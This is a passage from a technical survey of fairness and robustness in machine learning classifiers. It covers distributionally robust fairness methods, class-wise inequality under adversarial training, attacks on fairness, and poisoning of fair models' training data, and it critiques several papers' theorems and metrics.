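where $U$ measures the difference between groups among people with a positive label. They replace the usual measure of equal opportunity with an approximation based on log-probabilities, which makes the problem convex for logistic regression if $\eta$ is small enough. The uncertainty set $\mathcal Q_\rho$ is a Wasserstein ball in which every combination of group and label keeps its share of the population. It therefore covers changes in what people within a combination look like, whereas Maity and colleagues hold losses within groups fixed and let the proportions change.

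The table shows results on four datasets, with only 150 training examples from each. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Accuracy, fair and robust | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fair | Gap, fair and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Adult | 80% | 80% | 79% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
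| COMPAS | 65% | 65% | 58% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Arrhythmia | 63% | 62% | 61% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The fairness penalty alone did little to reduce the fairness gap on the drug use and COMPAS datasets. Adding robustness reduced the gap on both, though accuracy on COMPAS fell by seven points. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so the experiment shows that robustness helps a model trained on a small sample stay fair on new data from the same population. It does not test whether the model stays fair when the population changes.

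Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, did test such moves. Their method doesn't require the developer to know what kind of shift to expect. It puts the uncertainty set around the statistical dependence between predictions and groups, rather than around the data. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, let $r$ be the size of the correlation between them. Apart from constants, the ordinary penalty is $r^2$. In one version of the method, the correlation can grow by up to $\varepsilon$, and the penalty becomes

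$$(r+\varepsilon)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon r+\varepsilon^2.$$

The ordinary penalty has almost no slope when $r$ is near zero, so training does little to remove the last traces of dependence. The term $2\varepsilon r$ has a constant slope of $2\varepsilon$, so it keeps pushing $r$ toward zero even when $r$ is small.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn trained income models on California data and tested them on all 50 US states, with four groups defined by race and sex. They tuned every method to violate equal opportunity by 0.02 in training. Across the states, the average violation was 0.035 for the best version of Dr. FERMI, their robust method, and 0.051 for the same kind of fairness penalty without robustness. Robust training thus prevented about half of the increase, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.7% compared with 70.2%. The other three methods had violations between 0.065 and 0.135. A version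 of Dr. FERMI that also used conditional value at risk to protect accuracy was 70.9% accurate, with a violation of 0.047.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also state a much stronger theorem, which is false. They claim that for any distribution shift, some settings of the penalty's strength and of $\varepsilon$ bring the violation of demographic parity in the new population below any chosen level. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has no violation. For a counterexample, suppose that in the training data people repay exactly when they have savings, and that savings are equally common in both groups. A model that approves savers makes no errors and has no gap, so it is optimal under every setting. If all majority applicants and no minority applicants have savings in the new population, its gap is 100 points. The proof fails because it compares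 the trained model with a random guesser and treats the guesser's worst-case penalty as zero, when with an uncertainty set of radius $\varepsilon$ that penalty is $\varepsilon^2$.

### Fairness under noise

Photographs can also become blurred or noisy after training, and the damage may fall more heavily on some groups. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that considers small changes to the model's own parameters:

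$$\min_w\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon).$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours models whose loss changes little when their parameters change slightly, and these models tend to perform better on corrupted images. Because large groups contribute most to the average loss, they may get most of the benefit. FairSAM gives every group the same total weight and focuses training on images the model is likely to misclassify.

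Dai and colleagues evaluate fairness by how much accuracy each group loses to corruption. If $\Delta p^s$ is the difference between group $s$'s accuracy on clean training images and on corrupted test images, the measure is

$$\Delta p=\big|\Delta p^{s^+}-\Delta p^{s^-}\big|,$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. They report that FairSAM improved on other methods in both accuracy and this measure on two collections of faces, CelebA and FairFace.

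$\Delta p$ can be low even when a model is much less accurate for one group than for another. If one group's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the other's from 75% to 60%, $\Delta p$ is zero, but the gap between them is still 20 points. A developer can also lower $\Delta p$ by making the model worse on clean images of the group that loses most, since that group then has less accuracy to lose. Finally, $\Delta p$ doesn't distinguish ordinary overfitting from damage caused by noise, because the clean images come from the model's training data.

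## Does training against adversarial examples protect all groups equally?

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on altered inputs, so, like ordinary training, it can produce a good average while performing badly for some groups. Researchers call this problem "robust fairness", a name that covers two questions. In most papers they ask whether a model resists attack equally well for every output class, such as cats and trucks, and in a smaller number they ask whether it does so for every protected group. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that equality between classes may differ from fairness as other researchers define it.

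Equal error rates across classes don't guarantee equal error rates across protected groups, or vice versa. In the loan model, the classes are the people who would repay and the people who would default. If the model errs on 10% of each class, it treats the classes equally, but every reliable applicant it refuses could belong to the minority. If it refuses 5% of reliable applicants and approves 20% of defaulters in every protected group, it satisfies equalised odds, but it errs four times as often on defaulters as on reliable applicants.

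### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR10, a dataset with the same number of photographs for each of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and with these changes the ordinary network misclassified every image. The table shows error rates for the ordinary network without an attack, and for the adversarially trained network with and without one.

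| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the error under attack for every class, but by 66 points for cars and only 17 for cats. The ordinary network had no gap under attack only because it failed completely on all ten classes. On unaltered images, adversarial training widened the error gap between cats and cars from 9.5 points to 28.7. The error rate roughly tripled for both, so the proportional change was more even. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with another network, another dataset, another type of attack and randomised smoothing.

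They explain the gap with a model in which each class follows a normal distribution and one class is more spread out. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class has mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and both are equally common. The classifier only has to choose a threshold, and $-0.34$ gives the fewest errors.

An attacker who can move every point by 1 will move it towards the other class. Adversarial training therefore faces classes centred at $-1$ and 1, for which the best threshold is 0.24. The resulting error rates are:

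| Threshold | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($-0.34$) | 5% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Adversarial ($0.24$) | 1% | 19% | 11% | 35% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but it opens a 24-point gap in error between classes that had equal error under the ordinary threshold. The easy class is more tightly packed near the boundary, so when the attack pushes the classes together, moving the threshold towards the hard class prevents more errors on easy examples than it adds on hard ones.

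The model does not fully explain the results on photographs. In the example, the easy class gains accuracy on unaltered data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR10 raised the error for cars as well. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, point instead to similarity between classes. Cats resemble several other classes, and attacks mostly cause images of them to be misclassified as dogs, birds, deer or frogs.

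### Larger perturbations

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, varied the size of the changes used in training from 4 to 16 on the same pixel scale, then tested each network on changes of up to 16. Under a fast one-step attack, stronger training raised one network's average accuracy from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, but accuracy fell on the most vulnerable classes, cats (from 12.0% to 7.8%) and deer. The standard deviation across classes grew from 11 to 20 points.

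The results look different under a stronger attack with 20 steps. Average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from about 3 points to 12. But accuracy can't vary much between classes when the average is only 3%, and the spread fell relative to the average. So whether stronger training makes a network less equal depends partly on whether researchers measure differences in points or relative to the average.

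Ma and colleagues proved that, in a Gaussian model, the variance across classes grows with the size of the training perturbation, and proposed adding that variance to the loss as a penalty. Their penalty has the same form as the one in risk extrapolation, with classes as the environments. It had a modest effect with the largest training perturbations, reducing the variance across classes by about 6% under the one-step attack and 17% under the 20-step attack, and slightly raising average accuracy.

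### Helping the weakest class

Xu and colleagues start from a network that has already had adversarial training and repeat three steps:

1. Measure each class's error on validation images, separating mistakes on the unaltered images from correct predictions that an attack can overturn.
2. If either figure exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as five points, give that kind of error more weight for that class, or train the class on larger perturbations.
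3. Train the network further with the new settings, and return to step 1.

Adding weight alone did little for robustness. When the researchers gave more weight to overturned predictions for deer, fewer deer were vulnerable to attack, but the network misclassified more unaltered images of deer. Larger perturbations worked better. Combining the two remedies raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 17.3% to 30.5%, but it also raised average error on unaltered images from 15.5% to 17.0%.

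Class-optimal distribution adversarial training, the method of Zhi and colleagues, applies DRO to the classes. It has the same objective as FairDRO, with output classes in place of protected groups, so here the two fields do share an algorithm. If $R_k$ is the average adversarial loss in class $k$ and $\eta$ is the radius of the chi-square ball, the weight of class $k$ is

$$q_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}\right),$$

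where $K$ is the number of classes, and $\bar R$ and $\mathrm{sd}(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses. With ten classes and $\eta=0.25$, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets 15% of the weight instead of 10%.

Zhi and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities, but the weights can become negative, as in FairDRO. This can happen in their method once $\eta$ exceeds $1/(K-1)$, which is one ninth with ten classes. They recommend values of $\eta$ below 1, which does not rule out levelling down.

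Other methods use other uncertainty sets from DRO. Worst-class adversarial training minimises the highest loss of any class, as Group DRO does for groups, and CFOL builds on conditional value at risk. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) introduces FAAL, which uses KL divergence to limit how far the class weights can move. FAAL needs only two further passes over the training data.

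Jin and colleagues argue that one weakness of reweighting is that the class with the lowest accuracy on attacked training images may not have the lowest accuracy on new images. In their experiments, reweighting made the class rankings on training and new images agree even less. They instead penalise the largest singular value of the network's confusion matrix, which records how often an attack makes the network mistake each class for each other class. Each column adds up to one class's error rate, so the largest column sum is the worst class's error rate. The largest singular value bounds that rate up to a constant factor.

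The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. The ResNet-18 results come from Zhi and colleagues, and the others come from Jin and colleagues. Only results for the same network are comparable.

| Network | Method | Average | Worst class |
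|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Larger weights and perturbations | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Worst-class training | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Class-optimal distribution | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Larger weights and perturbations | 50.0% | 35.4% |
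| WideResNet-34-10 | FAAL | 52.5% | 35.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Confusion penalty | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, with a million generated images | Adversarial training | 63.3% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16, with a million generated images | Confusion penalty | 62.7% | 39.3% |

A developer can thus raise the worst class's accuracy by 12 or 13 points with almost no loss in average accuracy. The better methods perform similarly, and the class-optimal method leads worst-class training by only 14 test images. Even the best network in the table is 23 points less accurate on its worst class than on average.

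Progress is harder to see with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test images each, the class-optimal method raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image.

Changing the labels can also help the hardest classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained networks on soft labels, which assign most of the probability to the correct class and spread the rest over the others. In one test, they gave the correct label a probability of 95% for examples from hard classes and 65% for examples from easy ones, instead of 80% for all. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average stayed at about 52%.

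### An audit of 22 models

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warned early on that an average can give a false sense of security, since an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable class. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, offer a way to check a finished model without running any attacks. They give each image $x$ with true label $y$ the score

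$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),\,0\Big\},$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the model's confidence in class $j$. They average the scores within each class and report four numbers: the gap between the best and worst classes, the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality relative to the mean), the worst class's score, and the mean minus a penalty for the gap.

Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 CIFAR10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Because the models were trained with many different methods, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images themselves. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, two of the five models scored zero on at least one class.

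Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores tend to have larger gaps. But by their own figures, choosing the model with the smallest gap can mean choosing one that is worse for every class. The CIFAR10 model with the smallest gap, 0.11, has an average score of 0.105 and a worst-class score of 0.047. The model with the highest average, 0.526, has a gap of 0.32, but its worst class scores 0.335, three times the other model's average. Its Gini coefficient is also lower, at 0.105 compared with 0.194.

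The scores are less reliable than the paper suggests when it describes $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. They depend on the model's confidences, which a temperature setting can raise or lower without changing any prediction. With the version used for ImageNet, lowering the temperature pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards the maximum of 1.25. If the bound were valid, even undefended networks would resist changes of nearly that size, but adversarial examples show that they do not. The scores are still useful as a quick indicator, since after calibration their ranking of the 17 CIFAR10 models was close to the ranking by measured robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

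### Men and women under attack

A model can be equally accurate for two protected groups and still be easier to attack for one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2021) studies how far members of different groups are from a model's decision boundary, because an attacker needs only a small change to flip the decision for someone close to it. Suppose a loan model is right about 90% of applicants in each group, and an attacker can shift any score by up to 0.05. If 5% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants are classified correctly but score within 0.05 of the threshold, accuracy under attack falls to 85% for the majority and 70% for the minority.

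In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested how adversarial training affects such gaps on the Adult income data. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network to predict which of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000. The models did not receive a person's sex. The attacker could alter six numerical features, including age, working hours and capital gains, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

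Their third training method adds a fairness budget $\tau$ to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{adversarial loss}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big(\bar p_{\text{men}}-\bar p_{\text{women}}\big)^2\le\tau,$$

where $\bar p$ is a group's average predicted probability on attacked examples. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 points. After each pass through the data, the algorithm increases the penalty if the model exceeds the budget and relaxes it if the model is within it. The budget applies to probabilities, so it does not strictly limit the gap in final decisions.

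The table shows results without an attack first and under the strongest attack second, averaged over three runs. The parity gap is the share of men whom the model predicts to have a high income minus the share of women. The true-positive gap is the same difference among people who actually have a high income.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
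| Logistic | Ordinary | 76.5% / 64.1% | 19.0 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 14.0 |
| Logistic | Adversarial | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.5 / 19.2 | 17.3 / 16.1 |
| Logistic | Adversarial, with budget | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.1 / 9.2 | −3.0 / −2.7 |
| Network | Ordinary | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 |
| Network | Adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | 8.7 / 9.9 |
| Network | Adversarial, with budget | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 / −9.8 |

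The attack widened the ordinary models' parity gaps by about five points. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of this growth for logistic regression and 89.5% for the network, but it left the original gap of about 19 points almost unchanged. The training made the models' decisions more stable, including the unequal ones. Rivas and Korn Sooksatra had earlier found that adversarial training could also worsen a measure of equalised odds on Adult.

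The budget roughly halved the parity gap and cost three to five points of balanced accuracy. It also reversed the average true-positive gap, so women with high incomes became more likely than men with high incomes to get a correct prediction. Rivas and Frank explain how the measures are related with an identity. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group with high incomes, $T$ its true-positive rate and $F$ its false-positive rate, with subscripts for men and women. Then

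$$\text{parity gap}=\pi_m(T_m-T_w)+(1-\pi_m)(F_m-F_w)+(\pi_m-\pi_w)(T_w-F_w).$$

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and a model has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both. Equalised odds holds, so the first two terms are zero, but the third leaves a parity gap of ten points. To reduce the gap, the developer must either make the model less informative about women or give women a higher true-positive or false-positive rate than men. A tight limit on the parity gap can therefore produce unequal odds in the opposite direction.

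The gap between men's and women's true-positive rates reverses exactly when women's rate rises relative to men's by more than the original gap. For logistic regression without an attack, men's rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5, a relative change of 20.3 points, which exceeds the initial gap of 17.3. Rivas and Frank present this condition as part of a theorem that their measurements satisfy, but it follows from subtraction alone, so any reversal would satisfy it.

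Parity improved mostly because the models predicted high incomes for a smaller share of men. With logistic regression, that share fell by 8.4 points, while the share for women rose by 0.95. With the network, the men's share fell by 6.4 points and the women's rose by 1.8.

A tighter budget made these effects stronger. Under attack, reducing $\tau$ from 0.025 to 0.005 shrank the parity gap of logistic regression from 15.4 points to 0.3, but balanced accuracy fell from 70.7% to 59.0%, below the 64.1% achieved with ordinary training. The true-positive gap changed from 9.8 points in men's favour to 19.9 points in women's favour.

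With only three runs, the exact point of reversal is uncertain. The logistic model's gap of −3.0 at the middle budget has a standard deviation of 4.4 between runs, so that reversal could be chance, though the much larger reversals at the tightest budget are harder to dismiss. The study covers one dataset that records sex as male or female, and the attack may produce combinations of features that no real person has. During training, the attack could move each feature by only 0.1 standard deviations, despite a nominal limit of 0.3. Rivas and Frank also didn't train a model with the fairness budget but without adversarial examples, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes parity easier or harder to achieve.

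### Two kinds of robustness in conflict

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious correlations, which are a common source of unfairness. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed why with a linear model that predicts $Y$ as $\langle X,\theta\rangle$. If the attacker can add any $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$, the adversarial loss is

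$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2\Big],\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm, and the model can often achieve this by spreading its weight over more features.

Suppose a core feature always equals $Y$, and a spurious feature also equals $Y$ in the training data. A model that uses only the core feature has weights $(1,0)$, and one that uses both equally has weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. They make identical predictions in training. An attacker who can move the features by a total of $\epsilon$ in Euclidean norm ($p=q=2$) can shift the first model's prediction by $\epsilon$ but the second's by only $0.71\epsilon$, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, which fails when the spurious feature stops matching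 $Y$.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$ ($p=\infty$) does not have to divide a budget among them, and can shift either model's prediction by $\epsilon$. The scale of the features then determines which model is more robust. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a model that relies on it alone can use a weight of $\tfrac13$, so the attacker can shift its prediction by only $\epsilon/3$.

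Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. The adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds and less on objects, especially when training used the Euclidean norm. They also did worse when objects did not appear against their usual backgrounds. A spurious correlation in the training data could improve robustness to attack if the correlation also held in the test data.

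These experiments concern backgrounds, so they do not measure harm to protected groups, but the mechanism does not depend on what the spurious feature represents. If a hospital's training data link pneumonia with signs of a patient's sex, adversarial training may give those signs more weight, while Group DRO or a penalty for equalised odds would push the model to use them less.

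## Does enforcing fairness make a model easier to attack?

Adversarial training can leave some groups much less protected than others. Conversely, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that requiring a model to treat groups equally makes it easier to attack.

Their fairness criterion is risk parity, with the error rate as the loss. The error rate under attack has two parts, the mistakes that the model makes anyway and the correct predictions that the attack overturns. A fairness constraint can raise the first part simply by making the model less accurate. Tran and colleagues argue that it also raises the second, in three steps:

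1. To equalise error rates, the model moves its decision boundary away from the group it serves badly and towards the group it serves well.
2. The well-served group is often tightly packed, so many of its members now lie close to the boundary.
3. An attacker needs only a small change to push someone who is close to the boundary across it.

The theory treats each output class as a protected group, so the example of the easy and hard classes from the last section fits it. If the hard class is $K$ times as spread out as the easy one (twice, in the example), the threshold that gives both the same error rate is

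$$\theta_{\text{fair}}=\mu_{\text{easy}}+\frac{\mu_{\text{hard}}-\mu_{\text{easy}}}{K+1}=-2+\frac43=-0.67.$$

Adversarial training moves the threshold the other way, towards the hard class.

| Threshold | Error without attack (easy / hard) | Error under attack (easy / hard) | Average without attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair ($-0.67$) | 9% / 9% | 37% / 20% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
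| Ordinary ($-0.34$) | 5% / 12% | 25% / 25% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial ($0.24$) | 1% / 19% | 11% / 35% | 10.1% | 23.0% |

The attack overturns 19.5% of all predictions at the fair threshold and 16.8% at the ordinary one. It also undoes the equality that the fair threshold achieved, leaving the easy class with nearly twice the error rate of the hard class.

Tran and colleagues identify the average distance to the boundary as the cause, and prove that the fair threshold minimises it. When two equally common classes have the same error rate, as many points fall wrongly on one side as on the other, so half of all points lie on each side. The fair threshold is therefore the median, which always minimises the average distance. But the average distance is a crude measure of vulnerability. In the example it is 2.13 at the fair threshold and 2.14 at the ordinary one, a difference of less than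 1%. The number of correctly classified points within the attacker's reach matters more, and it is about a sixth higher at the fair threshold.

The conclusion also depends on the setting. Suppose a bank's majority group makes up 90% of applicants, and the bank can use only one of two features to make decisions. The first takes the values $-0.1$ and 0.1, and predicts repayment perfectly for the majority but no better than a coin toss for the minority. The second takes the values $-1$ and 1, and predicts repayment correctly for 90% of each group. Ordinary training picks the first feature, which is 95% accurate overall, but risk parity forces the bank to use the second. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can make every decision based on the first feature wrong, but cannot change any decision based on the second. Enforcing risk parity therefore raises accuracy under attack from 0%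 to 90%.

### Experiments on images

Tran and colleagues tested their argument on UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, and on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. As groups and labels they used ethnicity or age for the faces and the ordinary classes for the other images. They trained three kinds of network with the objective

$$\min_\theta\;L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_a\big|L_a(\theta)-L(\theta)\big|,$$

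where $L$ is the average loss, $L_a$ is the loss in group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fairness penalty.

As $\lambda$ rose, the gaps between groups shrank and the error on unaltered images generally grew. In the ethnicity task, the share of correct predictions that an attack could overturn was up to 9% larger for the fair networks than for the ordinary one. A method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest losses produced similar results. The researchers also report a sharp fall in distance to the boundary, but they measured it by the difference between the network's two highest confidences. The attack results are better evidence because a network can become less confident even if its boundary doesn't move.

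Their remedy is to limit how much any one example can contribute to the loss. For a label $Y$ of $-1$ or 1 and a score $f(X)$, the ramp loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ramp}}=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1-Yf(X))\big).$$

If the model gives a score of $-10$ to someone whose label is 1, the usual logarithmic loss is about 10 and the exponential loss about 22,000, but the ramp loss is 1. The first two losses have no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified people can dominate their group's average loss, and the fairness penalty then moves the decision boundary a long way to compensate. Tran and colleagues report that networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust in the vast majority of cases.

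However, the ramp loss is flat for every misclassified example, so training gets no gradient from those examples. It might therefore do little to improve accuracy for a group that the model mostly gets wrong. The later conference version, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), recommends the same remedy and extends the theory to more than one dimension.

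### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness

An attacker may want to make a model unfair rather than inaccurate. In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) study both kinds of attack and conclude that defending against one also helps against the other. An earlier version, *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023), explains how the attacks are related.

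Their attack on fairness widens the gap in average scores between two groups, so it targets demographic parity. To do this, it raises scores in the group that already has the higher average and lowers them in the other. An attack on accuracy instead lowers the scores of people who would repay and raises those of people who would default. The two attacks coincide for half of the combinations of group and label:

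| Applicant | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, would repay | Lowers the score | Raises the score | No |
| Majority, would default | Raises the score | Raises the score | Yes |
| Minority, would repay | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Yes |
| Minority, would default | Raises the score | Lowers the score | No |

A completely successful attack on fairness has a very different result from a completely successful attack on accuracy. Suppose again that a bank has 900 majority applicants, 80% of whom would repay, and 100 minority applicants, 50% of whom would repay. The attack on fairness makes the bank approve the whole majority and refuse the whole minority, yet 77% of its decisions are still correct. The attack on accuracy makes every decision wrong, but the model then satisfies equalised odds exactly because its error rates are 100%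 in both groups.

A defence can help even where the attacks pull in opposite directions, because both exploit how steeply the score changes with the input. If a small change in the input can raise an applicant's score a lot, a similar change in the opposite direction can usually lower it a lot. Training that flattens the score around an applicant protects against both. Chai and Wang extend this from one applicant to another by assuming that the slope of the score changes gradually. For a majority applicant $x$ and a minority applicant $x'$, both correctly approved, they derive the bound

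$$|\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}(x)|\le|\Delta_{\text{fairness}}(x')|+c\sum_t d(x_t,x'_t).$$

The left side is how far an attack on accuracy can move the majority applicant's score. The first term on the right is how far an attack on fairness can move the minority applicant's score, and $d(x_t,x'_t)$ is the distance between the two applicants at step $t$ of the attacks. The constant $c$ grows with the number of features, the size of each step and how fast the slope can change. If the groups have very different features, the distances are large and the bound is too loose to be useful. Even when the bound is tight, training against attacks on fairness lowers only an upper bound on the damage, which does not prove that the damage itself falls.

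The experiments give more direct support. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, a small attack raised the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Chai and Wang compared ordinary networks, networks with one of three fairness methods, and networks that combined these methods with adversarial training, on CelebA, Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. With the fairness methods alone, the gaps still grew sharply under attack. Adversarial training against attacks on accuracy slowed this growth, and combining it with a fairness method slowed it further. Training against attacks on fairness also made a network more accurate under attacks on accuracy.

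### Do the two results conflict?

Tran and colleagues strengthen a fairness penalty and measure how many more errors an attack can cause. Chai and colleagues mainly add adversarial training and measure how well fairness and accuracy hold up under attack. Both findings can be true of the same model, because a fairness constraint may move its decision boundary closer to some groups, and adversarial training may then make its accuracy and fairness more stable. The two teams use different fairness criteria, but they agree that a fairness constraint alone is not a defence.

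The two studies would conflict if one found that a fairness constraint makes an adversarially trained model easier to attack and the other found that it does not. Tran and colleagues come closest to testing this. When they combined adversarial training with their fairness penalty on the ethnicity task, larger training perturbations made the networks more robust at every penalty strength, but considerably less accurate on unaltered images. A stronger penalty still reduced their measure of distance to the decision boundary.

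In the income experiment by Rivas and Frank, by contrast, the fairness budget made the models less accurate without making them easier to attack. The attack lowered the balanced accuracy of their adversarially trained logistic regression by 2.1 points without the budget and 1.8 with it, and that of the neural network by 3.3 and 3.2 points, respectively.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data. Cresswell (2025) lists this danger alongside the shorter distance to the boundary in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a review that deliberately focuses on harmful interactions. Many fairness methods give a small group more influence over the model, which also gives more influence to any bad records in that group. If a bank trains a model on 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority group, and 10 of the minority records are wrong, those 10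 carry 1% of the weight in ordinary training and 5% when both groups count equally.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that if an adversary can replace a fixed share of the training records, chosen at random, with anything, no learning algorithm can always reach the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable increase in unfairness is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population. For example, if 1% of all records are corrupted, all in one group, they make up 10% of that group's records if its share is 10%, but half if its share is 2%. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) also finds that small groups are more vulnerable, and notes that the same corruption model can describe natural flaws in data.

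Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, measured the effect on the COMPAS dataset. They trained models constrained to an equalised odds gap of at most 0.01 on the training data. The average gap on test data was 0.06 when the training data was clean and 0.37 when the researchers added deliberately chosen records equal to a tenth of the clean data. A model without a fairness constraint had a gap of 0.21 with clean data and 0.26 under attack, so the attacked model was less fair with the constraint than without it.

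Accuracy also fell more under tighter constraints. The corrupted records make the small group look harder to predict, so the model can satisfy the constraint by levelling down, or becoming worse for the majority. Randomly flipped labels raised the gap only to 0.07, so the main danger in this experiment was deliberate corruption rather than careless labelling. The researchers had removed the hardest examples from the clean data, which made the effect of corruption easier to see but the data less realistic.

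### Defences that pursue both aims

*FR-Train* (Roh and colleagues, 2020) addresses the risk that a fairness method will treat corrupted records as further bias, overcorrect, and lose more accuracy than it should. It builds on adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against an adversary that guesses people's group, and adds a second adversary that compares the training data with a small set of trusted examples. The method then reduces the influence of records that look corrupted. Someone has to collect and check the trusted examples, which need to include enough members of small groups. The method has no guarantee comparable to a robustness certificate.

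Corruption is harder to find in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without sharing their records. If the parties are banks, for example, each one trains a copy of the model on its own customers' records and sends the changes to a server, which averages them and returns the result. A malicious bank can send changes that make the shared model less fair but hardly less accurate, and defences that look for a loss of accuracy will miss them.

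Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, change how the server averages. Each bank reports $F_k$, the gap in true positive rates between groups for its own model, and receives the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)},\qquad\eta>1.$$

If three banks report gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the bank with the 0.8 gap gets 11% of the weight when $\eta=1.01$ and 19% when $\eta=1.32$, instead of one third.

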